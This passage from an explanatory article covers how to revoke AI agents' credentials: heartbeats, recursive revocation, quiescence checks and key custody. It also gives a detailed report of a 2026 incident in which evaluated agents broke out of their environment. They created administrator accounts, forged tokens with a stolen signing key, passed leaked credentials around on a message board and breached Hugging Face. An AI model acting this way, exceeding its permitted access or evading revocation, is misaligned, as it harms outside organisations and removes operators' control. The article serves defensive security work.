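To test this, Deochake shut down the parent agent of five working agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the five agents made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds measured. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The agents made about four calls a second in both tests, so with OAuth tokens they could have made around 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

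The OAuth figure again assumes that services don't recheck a token before it expires. If services checked every request, the operator could revoke all five tokens instead. The heartbeat scheme's advantage over that approach is that the operator doesn't have to know which sub-agents exist or be able to reach the services.

In another test, the parent had 48 agents below it on three levels. All of them lost access within 16 seconds after the parent stopped, against a calculated maximum of 20. In a separate stress test, an agent two levels down lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the calculated 8. Deochake also gave an agent a hostile instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. The model followed the instruction, but services rejected all ten of its attempts.

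Cutting off one sub-agent while keeping the others is less reliable. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but in the published design all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get it from another. To guard against this, the operator can also revoke the sub-agent's own credential, but that works only if the revocation reaches the services.

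According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), the scheme ends access throughout a hierarchy if its assumptions about timing and keys hold. But the scheme also assumes that each agent has a single parent, and some agents work for several others.

### What withdrawing one delegation should remove

Database designers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes permissions in System R, an experimental IBM database whose users could give others permission to read a table and to pass that permission on. When someone withdrew a permission, the system was supposed to end up as if they had never granted it. This required recursive revocation, meaning that if Ann gave a permission to Bob and Bob gave it to Carol, withdrawing Bob's also removed Carol's, unless she had it from someone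 else.

Bob and Carol may also have given the permission to each other. After Ann withdraws Bob's permission, each of them still appears to have it from the other. System R prevented this by recording the time of each grant and keeping a grant only if the person who made it already had the permission from an earlier surviving grant.

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations – A Classification*, distinguished eight kinds of revocation by combining three choices:

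- **Propagation.** The revocation either affects only one person or continues to everyone who received the permission through them.
- **Dominance.** The revocation either leaves grants from other people alone or also removes those that depend on the person revoking.
- **Resilience.** The revocation either deletes the permission, so that somebody can grant it again, or adds a prohibition that overrides later grants.

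When a report is cancelled, it makes sense to delete the agent's permission, extend the revocation to its sub-agents, and leave permissions granted by other people in place. If an attacker has taken over the agent, explicitly prohibiting its access is safer than only deleting the permission, because another agent might otherwise authorize it again.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a system for revoking delegations between AI agents, give an exact rule for which agents should lose their authority. The rule treats the agents as points in a graph G and each delegation as a link from one agent to another. The set reach(G) contains every agent that the user's authority reaches by following the links. If someone withdraws a link e, the agents to remove are

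reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so these are the agents that the user's authority reached before the withdrawal but not after, because every route from the user to them used the withdrawn link. A program can find them by searching the graph once with the link and once without it. For 2,000 agents, this took about two milliseconds.

Suppose the manager (U) authorizes the reporting agent (A) and a billing agent (B). A and B both authorize a shared agent (S) that looks up customers, and S authorizes a translation agent (T). Only A authorizes an agent that draws charts (X). The table compares the rule with a simple cascade, which removes the agent at the end of the withdrawn link and everything below it.

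| Withdrawn link | Agents removed by the VERA rule | Agents removed by a simple cascade |
|---|---|---|
| U to A | A, X | A, X, S, T |
| A to S | None | S, T |
| S to T | T | T |
| A to S and B to S together | S, T | S, T |

When the manager withdraws the reporting agent's authority, the simple cascade also stops the billing agent's customer lookups, although nobody wanted to cancel those.

The last row shows how withdrawing several links at once can miss agents. Withdrawing only the link from A to S, or only the link from B to S, removes no agents, because S still has authority through the other link. When both links are withdrawn, a program that works out each withdrawal from the original graph and combines the results therefore leaves S and T running with no authority. In tests on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of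 cases. The program can avoid the mistake by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 workflow setups in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the setups, at least one agent had several parents. The simple cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals. A cascade that stopped at the boundary of one organisation was right in 49.0%, but missed agents in all 880 cases where agents in another organisation should have lost authority. The VERA rule was right every time, but only because it also defined the right answer. Since the researchers designed the workflows themselves, the percentages don't show how often companies would run into these errors.

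The VERA rule doesn't depend on when each delegation happened, so its result can differ from that of Griffiths and Wade's rule. Suppose A authorizes X at 10:00, B authorizes A at 11:00, and the manager withdraws the link from U to A at noon. Under both rules, A keeps its authority through B. X also keeps its authority under the VERA rule, but loses it under Griffiths and Wade's because at 10:00 A's only authority came from the withdrawn link. The difference matters most if A has already stopped and can't authorize X again.

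To apply either rule, the operator has to keep records of links that currently seem unnecessary. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves this with a small example. An owner authorizes agents v, p and q, and in one version q also authorizes p. In both versions, the only route to v is directly from the owner. The owner then withdraws the direct links to v and p, and p tries to authorize v. This is allowed only if q had authorized p. A service that had stored only v's current route couldn't tell the two cases apart.

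The VERA rule determines which agents have authority but doesn't assess whether they can be trusted. If an attacker controlled the reporting agent, that agent may have sent S harmful instructions, yet the rule leaves S running because B still authorizes it. Liu and colleagues accept that a broader revocation may be appropriate when someone has stolen a key. After an attack, the operator should probably suspend every agent that A could have influenced, then restore the ones it has checked.

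### What a shared agent should keep

S is still running after the manager withdraws the reporting agent's authority, but it may need to lose some of its permissions. Suppose A let S read customers' addresses and B let S read their invoices. S should lose access to the addresses and keep access to the invoices. The operator gets this result by applying the VERA rule to each permission separately, using a graph that contains only the links that pass that permission on. If S had let T read the addresses, T would lose access to them too.

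If A and B both gave S the addresses and one parent's approval is withdrawn, S keeps them under the VERA rule, because under that rule either parent's approval is enough. If company policy requires both parents to approve, S should lose the permission. Liu and colleagues state that such policies need a different rule.

S may also be in the middle of a lookup for the cancelled report. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose recording which approvals would be enough for each piece of work and which of them the work is using. If either A's or B's approval would be enough, S can finish the lookup under B's, but only after the system checks B's approval again and confirms that the remaining work is exactly the same.

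This seems to be the right answer to whether S should continue. B's approval for billing lookups shouldn't let S finish a mailing list for A, even though both tasks read the same customer records. Without the new check, the reporting agent could keep its cancelled work going by handing it to an agent that has another parent.

### Queued, scheduled and half-finished work

A job may no longer depend on the credential that started it. If the reporting agent queues an export and the queue checks the token only on arrival, the export can run hours after the token is revoked. A scheduled query may use the scheduler's own credential instead of the agent's. In a half-finished purchase, the seller may already hold a reservation that it can turn into an order without contacting the agent again.

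Zhu and Wang point out that cancelling a task may not stop the work either. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request that the other system tries to carry out. An operator might receive confirmation of the cancellation, revoke the token and see the agent's process exit, even though a queued job will still run.

Some work may start because the agent has stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Companies use such programs legitimately, for instance to start a backup system. The operator has to disable the task before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement should take over first.

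Lu proposes a shutdown controller that keeps a record of everything each agent has started or delegated. Neither the agents being shut down nor their sub-agents can change the record. The controller uses it to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke permissions. An independent program then checks that nothing is still running or waiting. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well, because nobody can tell which tasks belong to the agent.

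Zhu and Wang want to be able to certify that one approval, such as the manager's, can no longer cause anything new to happen. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, because the approval is the root of all the authority that came from it. Their method has two main parts. A cut is a permanent record at the issuer that ends the approval, so the issuer creates nothing more under it. A fence is a check at a service that refuses any further operation relying on that approval. The method works like this:

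1. The issuer makes the cut and fixes the list of services and connections to check.
2. Each service on the list puts up its fence. It also records the operations it had already accepted, with proof that it accepted them before the fence.
3. Each service finds the remaining work that depends on the approval. It ends that work or moves it to another valid approval.
4. The services account for every job that passed between them.
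5. A separate program checks their reports and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

The services need to account for jobs in transit because both can truthfully report being idle while a job is moving between them. One may report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a job, and the other may report that it has received nothing just before the job arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give each job a unique number and match each one sent with its arrival, refusal or expiry.

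They tested 17 scenarios on one computer. In some of them, a worker had already scheduled an operation when the order to stop came:

| Measure | Operations that still went through |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had opened an old copy of the records. All 17 scenarios ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

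These tests used dummy operations and no outside services, so they show that the program follows its design but not that the method works with real mail or payment providers. If a provider offers no way to list or block pending work, the verdict has to be indeterminate, and waiting longer doesn't change that unless the work is known to expire.

The certificate doesn't undo anything that a service accepted before its fence. If the reporting agent's order has already gone through, someone with separate authority has to cancel it or arrange a refund.

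### When revocation is complete

An operator may want to announce that revocation is complete as soon as the services have received the message. Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on VERA, argue against this in the October 2026 study of gateways described earlier. They define the revocation of a delegation e as complete over an observation period W if

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

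At C0, the first of the stages listed earlier, the issuer has recorded the revocation. At C4, the fifth stage, the gateway has confirmed its block. At C5, the sixth, no forbidden effect has come through that gateway during the observation period.

The researchers prove that the stages up to storing the message can't show that a revocation is complete. Those stages can look the same, as they did in the experiment, whether every gateway then blocks the agent or one never gets the message and lets a call through.

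The researchers also compared three ways of deciding on eight test cases, only one of which was truly complete:

| Evidence required | Cases wrongly declared complete |
|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the message | 7 |
| Every gateway has confirmed the block | 5 |
| Every gateway has confirmed, and the observation period has ended with no forbidden calls or effects | 0 |

In three of the five errors in the second row, a forbidden effect had already occurred. In the fourth, the observation period was still open, and in the fifth, evidence about effects was missing. The researchers chose the cases to test their own program, so the numbers don't show how common such errors are.

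Finding no effects is weak evidence that the revocation worked if the agent didn't try anything. In 3 of 20 live runs where the gateways had received the revocation, the agent made no further calls, and the researchers recorded no verdict for those runs. Presenting the revoked token at each gateway, as suggested earlier, gives better evidence.

A gateway that misses a revocation may not receive it later. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, the sender treats it as delivered and doesn't send it again, even if the receiver never passed it on. The operator therefore needs a way to resend the revocation to any gateway that hasn't confirmed it.

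Liu and colleagues' definition covers one delegation and the gateways on a fixed list. An operator withdrawing an agent's authority also has to deal with sub-agents and work in progress. It seems reasonable to say that revocation is complete only if all of the following are true:

1. The issuer has ended the approval and creates no more credentials under it, including through renewals and token exchange.
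2. The operator has worked out which agents lost which permissions, taking all the withdrawals together.
3. Every service and gateway that might accept those agents' credentials has confirmed that it refuses them.
4. All queued, scheduled and half-finished work under the approval has ended or continues under another approval that the issuer has checked.
5. Somebody has looked for new effects over a stated period, using records that the agents can't change, and has found none.

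These conditions depend on the operator's list of services, which may leave out a forgotten gateway. The operator should therefore state which services the claim covers and how long the observation lasted.

For some agents, the operator can avoid much of this work by waiting for the tokens to expire. If the reporting agent and its sub-agents have 15-minute tokens that only the issuer can renew, the operator only has to stop the renewals and wait. The operator then doesn't need confirmation from gateways that check expiry at every request, but still has to look for queued exports and queries scheduled for the morning, because those may run without the tokens.

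Suppose the database and the queue confirm that they have stopped all work for the cancelled report, but the company's mail provider can't confirm whether a scheduled message is still waiting. The operator can report that the agents can no longer read the database, but shouldn't report that revocation is complete until the provider confirms that it has cancelled or already sent the message.

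## Agents that can issue themselves new credentials: the 2026 OpenAI case

Revoking an agent's credentials works only if the agent can't make new ones. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing several times gained the ability to create credentials, and got back into systems after the company revoked the ones they held.

### Using a credential and issuing one

A token lets an agent take certain actions until the token expires or somebody revokes it. If the agent can also issue tokens, it decides what they allow, whose name they carry and how long they last.

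The power to issue new credentials usually comes from the signing key, a secret key that the issuer uses to sign each token's number, permissions and expiry time. The database checks the signature with the matching public key, then checks the expiry time and the list of revoked token numbers.

Suppose the reporting agent has the signing key. The manager cancels the report, and the issuer revokes token number 1. The agent then signs token number 2, with the same permissions and an end time a year away, and the database accepts it. The issuer has no record of number 2, so nobody knows to revoke it. If an engineer finds it in the database's log and adds it to the revocation list, the agent can sign another token with a number that isn't on the list. It could also sign a token in the name of a database administrator.

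Checking every token with the issuer helps if the issuer looks each one up in a record of the tokens it created. Token number 2 isn't in that record, so the issuer reports it as inactive. An issuer that checks only the signature and the revocation list would approve it.

An agent can also have some power to issue credentials without the signing key:

| What the agent has | What it can create | What ends this |
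|---|---|---|
| A refresh token | More access tokens with the same permissions or fewer | Revoking the refresh token and any live access tokens |
| An administrator account at the issuer | Tokens and further accounts | Disabling the account, plus every account and token it created |
| An issuing function that requires no login | Whatever tokens that function gives out | Closing the function and revoking its tokens |
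| The signing key | Any token that services check by its signature | Replacing the key and rejecting everything it signed |

In some designs, the service that accepts tokens can also create them. A database that checks macaroons, for example, shares a secret key with the issuer, so an intruder who steals the key from the database can create tokens. If the issuer uses a key pair instead, the database holds only the public key, which can't sign tokens.

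### Replacing a stolen signing key

To shut out a party that has the signing key, the operator has to do five things:

1. Remove the intruder from the machine that holds the key. Otherwise the intruder can take the new key as well.
2. Create a new pair of keys.
3. Have every relying service stop accepting the old public key. From then on, services refuse everything the old key signed, including tokens the issuer created properly.
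4. Give new tokens to legitimate agents, after they prove their identity in a way that doesn't depend on the old key.
5. Find and remove whatever the intruder created with forged tokens, such as accounts.

Whoever has the key can write any date into a token, so a forged token can look older than the theft. Rejecting only tokens dated after the theft would be less disruptive than rejecting them all, but it could let these forgeries through.

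When a signing key is replaced routinely, services accept both the old and new keys for a while so that tokens signed with the old one can expire. After a theft, that overlap gives the thief more time to use the stolen key. Dropping the old key at once cuts off every legitimate agent until it gets a new token. If 30,000 agents need new tokens and the issuer can create 100 a second, the last one waits five minutes.

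Accounts need separate treatment because an account created with a forged administrator token outlasts that token. The issuer treats the account as genuine and will give it tokens signed with the new key.

### Administrator accounts from a shared credential

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. The agents worked in closed environments, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI explains that many workloads used the same credential for this service by design. Revoking a shared credential for one agent also cuts off the others, and a log that records only the credential can't show which agent used it.

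At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents broke into the package service and used the shared credential to get an administrator token. Within 22 minutes they had created two accounts with administrator rights. If OpenAI had revoked only the shared credential at that point, the two accounts would still have worked. The agents also passed credentials to one another in messages they left on the service.

OpenAI investigated an alert on 27 June but let the run continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had made the service unavailable, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had administrator access. The accounts had existed for almost nine days by then.

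OpenAI took the service offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt copy running by 01:16 on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions that the agents had used to become administrators. These steps went beyond revocation by closing a known way of getting new credentials.

### Access regained after the revocation

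OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 52 hours after responders opened the incident, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service. By 16:01 they were again using the service to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI attributes the return to a separate, previously unknown flaw, so the agents had apparently not kept a credential from June. They could again reach the internet and communicate, but they had not regained administrator access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that posting messages required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn those permissions without also stopping the agents from installing software.

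On 9 July, the package service issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that hadn't logged in. The agents' later attempts to become administrators failed. A token for an anonymous user may allow little that an anonymous user couldn't already do, but if OpenAI had later required everyone to log in, a token issued before the change might have kept working for months.

The work of 5 and 6 July kept the agents from regaining administrator access to the package service for about seven and a half days, until 13 July on OpenAI's timeline.

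### Credentials that OpenAI could not revoke

By 9 July, the agents had found a leaked login in a public archive. It was for an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents used the account to store files, including more credentials.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens could be used to change data as well as read it. The agent posted them on a message board where other agents could copy them. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for the research group Redwood Research, count roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July. Under the cautious rule described earlier, the operator should assume that any of them had a copy.

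OpenAI had not issued these tokens, so it couldn't have revoked them even if it had known about them; only Hugging Face or the users could have. After a leak in 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported that the company had been expanding its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens. The 14 tokens in this case still worked in 2026, although OpenAI doesn't report how long they had been public.

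Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took many of the company's own credentials, including some for its private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. They also took signing material. According to OpenAI, an agent used a token forged with this material to download a private 731-megabyte file on 12 July. Hugging Face therefore also faced an intruder that could issue credentials, and revoking every token the company had created would not have invalidated the forged one.

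Hugging Face's forensic account describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked and rotated the affected credentials and begun a wider precautionary rotation, and it advised users to replace their own tokens. It was able to revoke the stolen credentials even though it didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it.

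### The signing key and the agents that found it later

At 08:46 on 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's rebuilt package service and took the key it used to sign tokens. They forged an administrator token, which the service accepted, and half an hour later they were using it to list the service's users, groups and permissions. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until an alert six days later.

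On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found what the earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that anyone could read without logging in: the stored key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. They used these to create a new administrator token. This didn't require any token, account or running program to survive from 13 July. OpenAI notes that agents able to generate new administrator credentials didn't need to keep a hidden program on the service.

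Deleting those files earlier would have prevented this rediscovery, but the key would still have been unsafe because the agents had also copied it to an external site, according to OpenAI's investigation. Once a copy is outside the operator's systems, the operator has to replace the key or shut down the services that trust it.

Later that day, agents got into OpenAI's cloud secret store and read 956 secrets, including master keys for the package service and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Replacing one signing key would no longer have been enough. At the $300 per credential assumed earlier, replacing all 956 would cost about $287,000, not counting any outages.

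At 16:48, an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. They deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after the agent created it. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Stopping the agents first was sensible, because an agent that still controls one administrator account can recreate the others. The number of these accounts also shows why an operator has to search for them. OpenAI's timeline gives creation times for only three, two of which were created in June on the service's earlier installation. An operator can find the rest by comparing the full list of accounts with the ones a person approved, using records the agents couldn't have changed.

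OpenAI describes rebuilding the affected systems, blocking the research workloads' access to the package service and then removing the service from that environment. It doesn't mention replacing the signing key as a separate step. A stolen signing key is useless if no service accepts its signatures, so these steps can work as well as replacing the key, provided no other service accepts it. OpenAI also locked down the weights of the models involved.

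On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already rotated two of them. This overlap helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same incident.

### How well the sources support this history

OpenAI is the only source for much of what happened inside its systems: the administrator accounts of 26 June, the revocation of 5 July, the theft of the signing key, its reuse on 19 July and the removal of the 22 accounts.

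Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 July or later. Their findings support several points in OpenAI's report, although they did not set out to confirm it and the events of 19 July were outside their scope. Agents were using the message board from 8 July, one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and agents had administrator access to the package service towards the end of the period. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and warn that these were often unreliable.

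Hugging Face confirms that the intruder took several of its service credentials and that the company revoked and rotated them. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, according to its explanation quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions date from 9 to 13 July, so they can't be used to confirm what OpenAI revoked on 5 July or removed on 20 July. For its own systems, Hugging Face used AI to list the affected credentials because there were too many actions to review by hand, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

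The two companies' accounts are not fully independent either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises an earlier OpenAI presentation, in which Hugging Face replied that the credentials OpenAI had found "were already revoked". In its later August report, OpenAI says this of only two credentials, which leaves open whether any others had been revoked. Hugging Face has also corrected its own timeline, as Dubach notes, but the correction concerns how long the attack lasted.

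### Whether revoking every issued credential ends access

After the revocation of 5 July, an operator in OpenAI's position might have reasoned that it had revoked all the credentials it had issued, so the agents had no access. Even if every service had received the revocation, this conclusion would depend on four premises:

| Premise | When it failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows every credential | 26 June to 5 July | Administrator accounts went unnoticed |
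| | 9 and 10 July | Agents found other organisations' exposed credentials |
| | 13 to 19 July | A forged administrator token went unnoticed |
| The agents can't issue new credentials | 26 June | Agents became administrators |
| | 9 July | Agents got year-long tokens without logging in |
| | 13 and 19 July | Agents signed their own administrator tokens |
| No route works without a credential | 8 July, probably | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service |
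| | 9 July | Agents took over an outside application that required no login |
| Nothing is left for other agents | 10 July | An agent posted the 14 tokens for others to use |
| | 19 July | Agents on a different model used the leftover key material |

The entry for 8 July is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't state whether the agents presented a credential. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, and the tokens issued the next day were anonymous, so the agents probably had no login. For the outside application, which a customer of the cloud company Modal ran, OpenAI confirms that the address required no authentication.

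The open route probably did the most damage, because the agents used it to reach the exposed tokens and the Organization 1 account. They then stored files in that account for the break-in that gave them the signing key. According to OpenAI's description, they had no way to issue credentials on the rebuilt service when it came online on 6 July. An operator who checked only for that ability on 6 July could have correctly concluded that the agents lacked it, but that would no longer have been true three days later.

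Revoking credentials and cleaning storage do not remove habits that a model has learned. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the July message board ran on a model trained while earlier agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. It also found that training had rewarded some models for probing their surroundings when the expected tools didn't work.

An operator can test most of these premises. After revoking the reporting agent's token, the company could start a new agent in the same environment without any credentials, and have it try to reach the database, obtain a token and find any keys left in shared storage. OpenAI now plans regular automated tests of its research environments using its own models. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that no route exists, since OpenAI's agents failed three times to reach outside addresses on 6 July and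 succeeded less than two days later. The test also can't find a token leaked elsewhere on the internet, so the new agent should have no more internet access than the real one would.

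## Key custody, escrow and the decision to revoke

The agents in the OpenAI case could forge tokens because the package service kept its signing key where an intruder could copy it. To withdraw a key, an operator has to know who can use it, who can copy it, and who has to agree to the withdrawal first.

### Four ways to keep a key

Suppose the company signs all its agents' tokens with one key. Under central custody, one team or service keeps the key and uses it on everyone's behalf. A backup is a second copy in case the first is lost. Key escrow means depositing the key, or shares of it, with a party that may release it only on stated conditions. Under split control, nobody can use the key alone.

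| Arrangement | Who can use the key | When | With whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central custody | The custodian | Every day | The custodian's |
| Backup | Whoever keeps the copy | After the working key is lost | The owner's |
| Escrow | The party named in the agreement | When the stated condition is met | The escrow holder's, after checking the condition |
| Split control | Several holders together | Whenever enough of them agree | That of the agreed number of holders |

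A backup key and an escrowed key may both be sealed copies in somebody's safe, but they differ in who decides when to open them. The company can ask for its backup at any time, while a law firm holding a key in escrow may hand it over only under a set condition, such as the company's bankruptcy.

Central custody makes revocation easy because the operator has to change only one system. But the custodian, like a broker, must be out of the agents' reach. Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a vault on the same machine as the agent has "only moved" the secret, not protected it.

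### Keys that a program can use but not read

A hardware security module is a device that creates and stores keys, carries out operations with them and never releases them in readable form. For the reporting agent's token, it would work like this:

1. The module creates a pair of keys and releases only the public one, which the database uses to check signatures.
2. After the manager approves the report, the issuer sends the module the contents of the token.
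3. The module checks that the issuer may use this key.
4. The module signs the contents and returns the signature.

To make a backup, the module encrypts the key so that only another module can decrypt it.

As with the chips described earlier, an intruder who takes over the issuer can still make the module sign things, including an administrator token. The agents that ran code on OpenAI's package service on 13 July could have done this too, but they couldn't have left the key for the agents that forged a new token six days later.

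Cutting the intruder off from the module stops them from forging more tokens, but it doesn't invalidate the ones already signed. The module's log can show how many signatures it made, and the operator can compare that number with the issuer's records. If any signatures are missing from those records, replacing the key is still the safest course.

### Any three of five shares

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into n shares so that any m of them can reconstruct it, while fewer than m reveal nothing about it. The method works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on.

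For 3 of 5, the key s is a number, and a program picks two more numbers, a and b, at random. It then computes

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

for x = 1 to 5 and gives each of five people one result. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, meaning that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Real keys need a very large prime, but 17 is enough to show the method.

Let the key be 11, with a = 4 and b = 1. The five shares are 16, 6, 15, 9 and 5. The first three holders can restore the key with a formula that follows from the shape of the curve:

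s = 3 × 16 − 3 × 6 + 15 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 11

If only the first two holders collude, they know that s = 30 + y, where y is the third share. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different key, and all are equally likely, so they learn nothing about the key. The key can therefore still be recovered if two of the five holders lose their shares, and it stays secret if two collude.

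Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing what they keep and a 1% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can restore the key | Chance that a thief can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% |
| Five complete copies | 1 in 3.2 million | 4.9% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.12% | About 1 in 100,000 |

These figures depend heavily on the shares being in separate places. If OpenAI had kept all five shares of a key in the cloud store from which agents read 956 secrets, splitting the key would have made no difference.

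When one holder is removed, the other four need new shares, computed with new random numbers, and have to destroy their old ones. Otherwise any two of them could still combine their old shares with the departed holder's share.

### Using the shares without assembling the key

Shamir's method protects a key only until somebody restores it. The whole key is then on one machine, and an intruder there can copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use their share separately.

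In one common type of encryption, the encrypted message includes a number c, and decrypting the message requires c raised to the power of the key. With the small numbers above, the key is 11, so decryption requires c¹¹, and c is chosen so that c¹⁷ = 1.

1. The first three holders compute c¹⁶, c⁶ and c¹⁵ on their own machines.
2. They send in these results but keep their shares.
3. A program combines the results as (c¹⁶)³ × c¹⁵ ÷ (c⁶)³ = c⁴⁵. Because c¹⁷ = 1, this equals c¹¹.

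The program can now decrypt only this message. Holders who change their minds can refuse to help decrypt later ones, whereas refusing would have no effect once the key had been restored. The holders also have to create the key jointly if it is never to exist in one place, because a program that splits an existing key holds the whole key while doing so.

The same idea works for signatures, so an issuer could split its signing key across five machines. But people can't approve 33 token renewals a second, so the machines would have to approve them automatically. If they sign whatever the issuer sends, someone who breaks into the issuer can still get a forged token. Each machine needs its own way to check that the manager approved the job.

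In many systems that require "three of five approvals", one program holds the whole key and waits for three people to click a button. The program can show the approvers what they are approving and can immediately remove an approver who has left. But an intruder who controls the program, or can edit its list of approvers, can use the key without any real approvals.

### Escrow with an outside party

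The best-known attempt at escrow was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it for lawful wiretaps. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while faking the data the agencies needed to identify its key. The chip was never widely used.

Few detailed proposals exist for putting AI agents' keys, or the keys that protect model weights, in escrow with an outsider. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security. The specialists rated eight areas, including key management for model weights, as highly important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. The ratings do not cover escrow, and some areas had as few as three raters.

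Escrow has no obvious purpose for the reporting agent's own token, because the issuer can create another if it is lost. Escrow makes more sense for keys that are hard to replace, such as one that decrypts stored data or model weights.

The argument for placing a key in escrow with an outsider is that an operator may have a financial reason to keep using a system it ought to stop. An outsider whose consent is necessary could refuse to let the operator continue. The outsider could also release the key if the company collapsed and customers needed their data.

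However, an escrow holder gives attackers one more place to steal the key from, and a court or government could order the holder to hand it over. The holder may be slow to respond when the company urgently needs the key. It also has to judge whether the escrow condition has been met, perhaps using only what the company chooses to report.

Escrow helps with revocation only if an outsider holds shares of the key that the company needs in order to use it. If the company keeps a working copy, the outsider's copy can't stop the company from using the key and only adds another way for someone to obtain it.

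If any m of n shares can restore the key, a party needs m shares to restore it alone and n − m + 1 to block its use. Under 3 of 5, both numbers are 3, so an auditor with enough shares to block the company could also use the key without the company. Under 4 of 5, an auditor with two shares can block the company but can't act alone. But the key is then lost if any two shares are lost, so the auditor could lose it by mislaying both of its own.

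An auditor's veto seems most useful with threshold decryption, because the auditor can exercise it each time the company needs the key. If the company needs the key only once, for example to load a model, the auditor cannot later withdraw what the company has already decrypted.

### When to revoke

Somebody with the power to revoke a credential still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Let p be the probability that someone is misusing the credential, C the cost of revoking it wrongly, and D the cost of failing to revoke it when misuse is happening. Revoking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and leaving the credential alone has an expected cost of p × D. Revoking is cheaper when

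p > C / (C + D)

If C is $10,000 and D is $1 million, the threshold is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%. The operator should then revoke even if there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

Operators can lower the threshold by giving each agent its own credential. Suppose 100 agents share one credential, and each agent loses $100 of work when its access is cut off. Wrongly revoking the shared credential costs $10,000. If the reporting agent has its own credential, wrongly revoking it costs $100, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000. A shared credential also makes p harder to estimate, because operators can't tell from the logs which agent used it.

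The formula also applies to automatic revocation. The monitoring program described earlier wrongly flagged about 30 of 30,000 agents every hour. Suppose it also catches real misuse about 0.3 times an hour. Then about 1% of its alerts are genuine, which is right at the threshold for revoking the shared credential. With separate credentials, revoking automatically on every alert costs about $3,000 an hour in lost work and prevents about $300,000 an hour in harm.

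Operators rarely know p or D this precisely. They may also underestimate D by counting only their own losses, even though an agent that breaks into another company does most of its harm there. Parnes (2026) makes a related complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that official guidance leaves victims exposed.

A 15-minute token that needs fresh approval at each renewal stops working unless someone approves it again. If the operator hesitates, some work is lost, whereas a credential without an end date would allow misuse to continue until someone revoked it.

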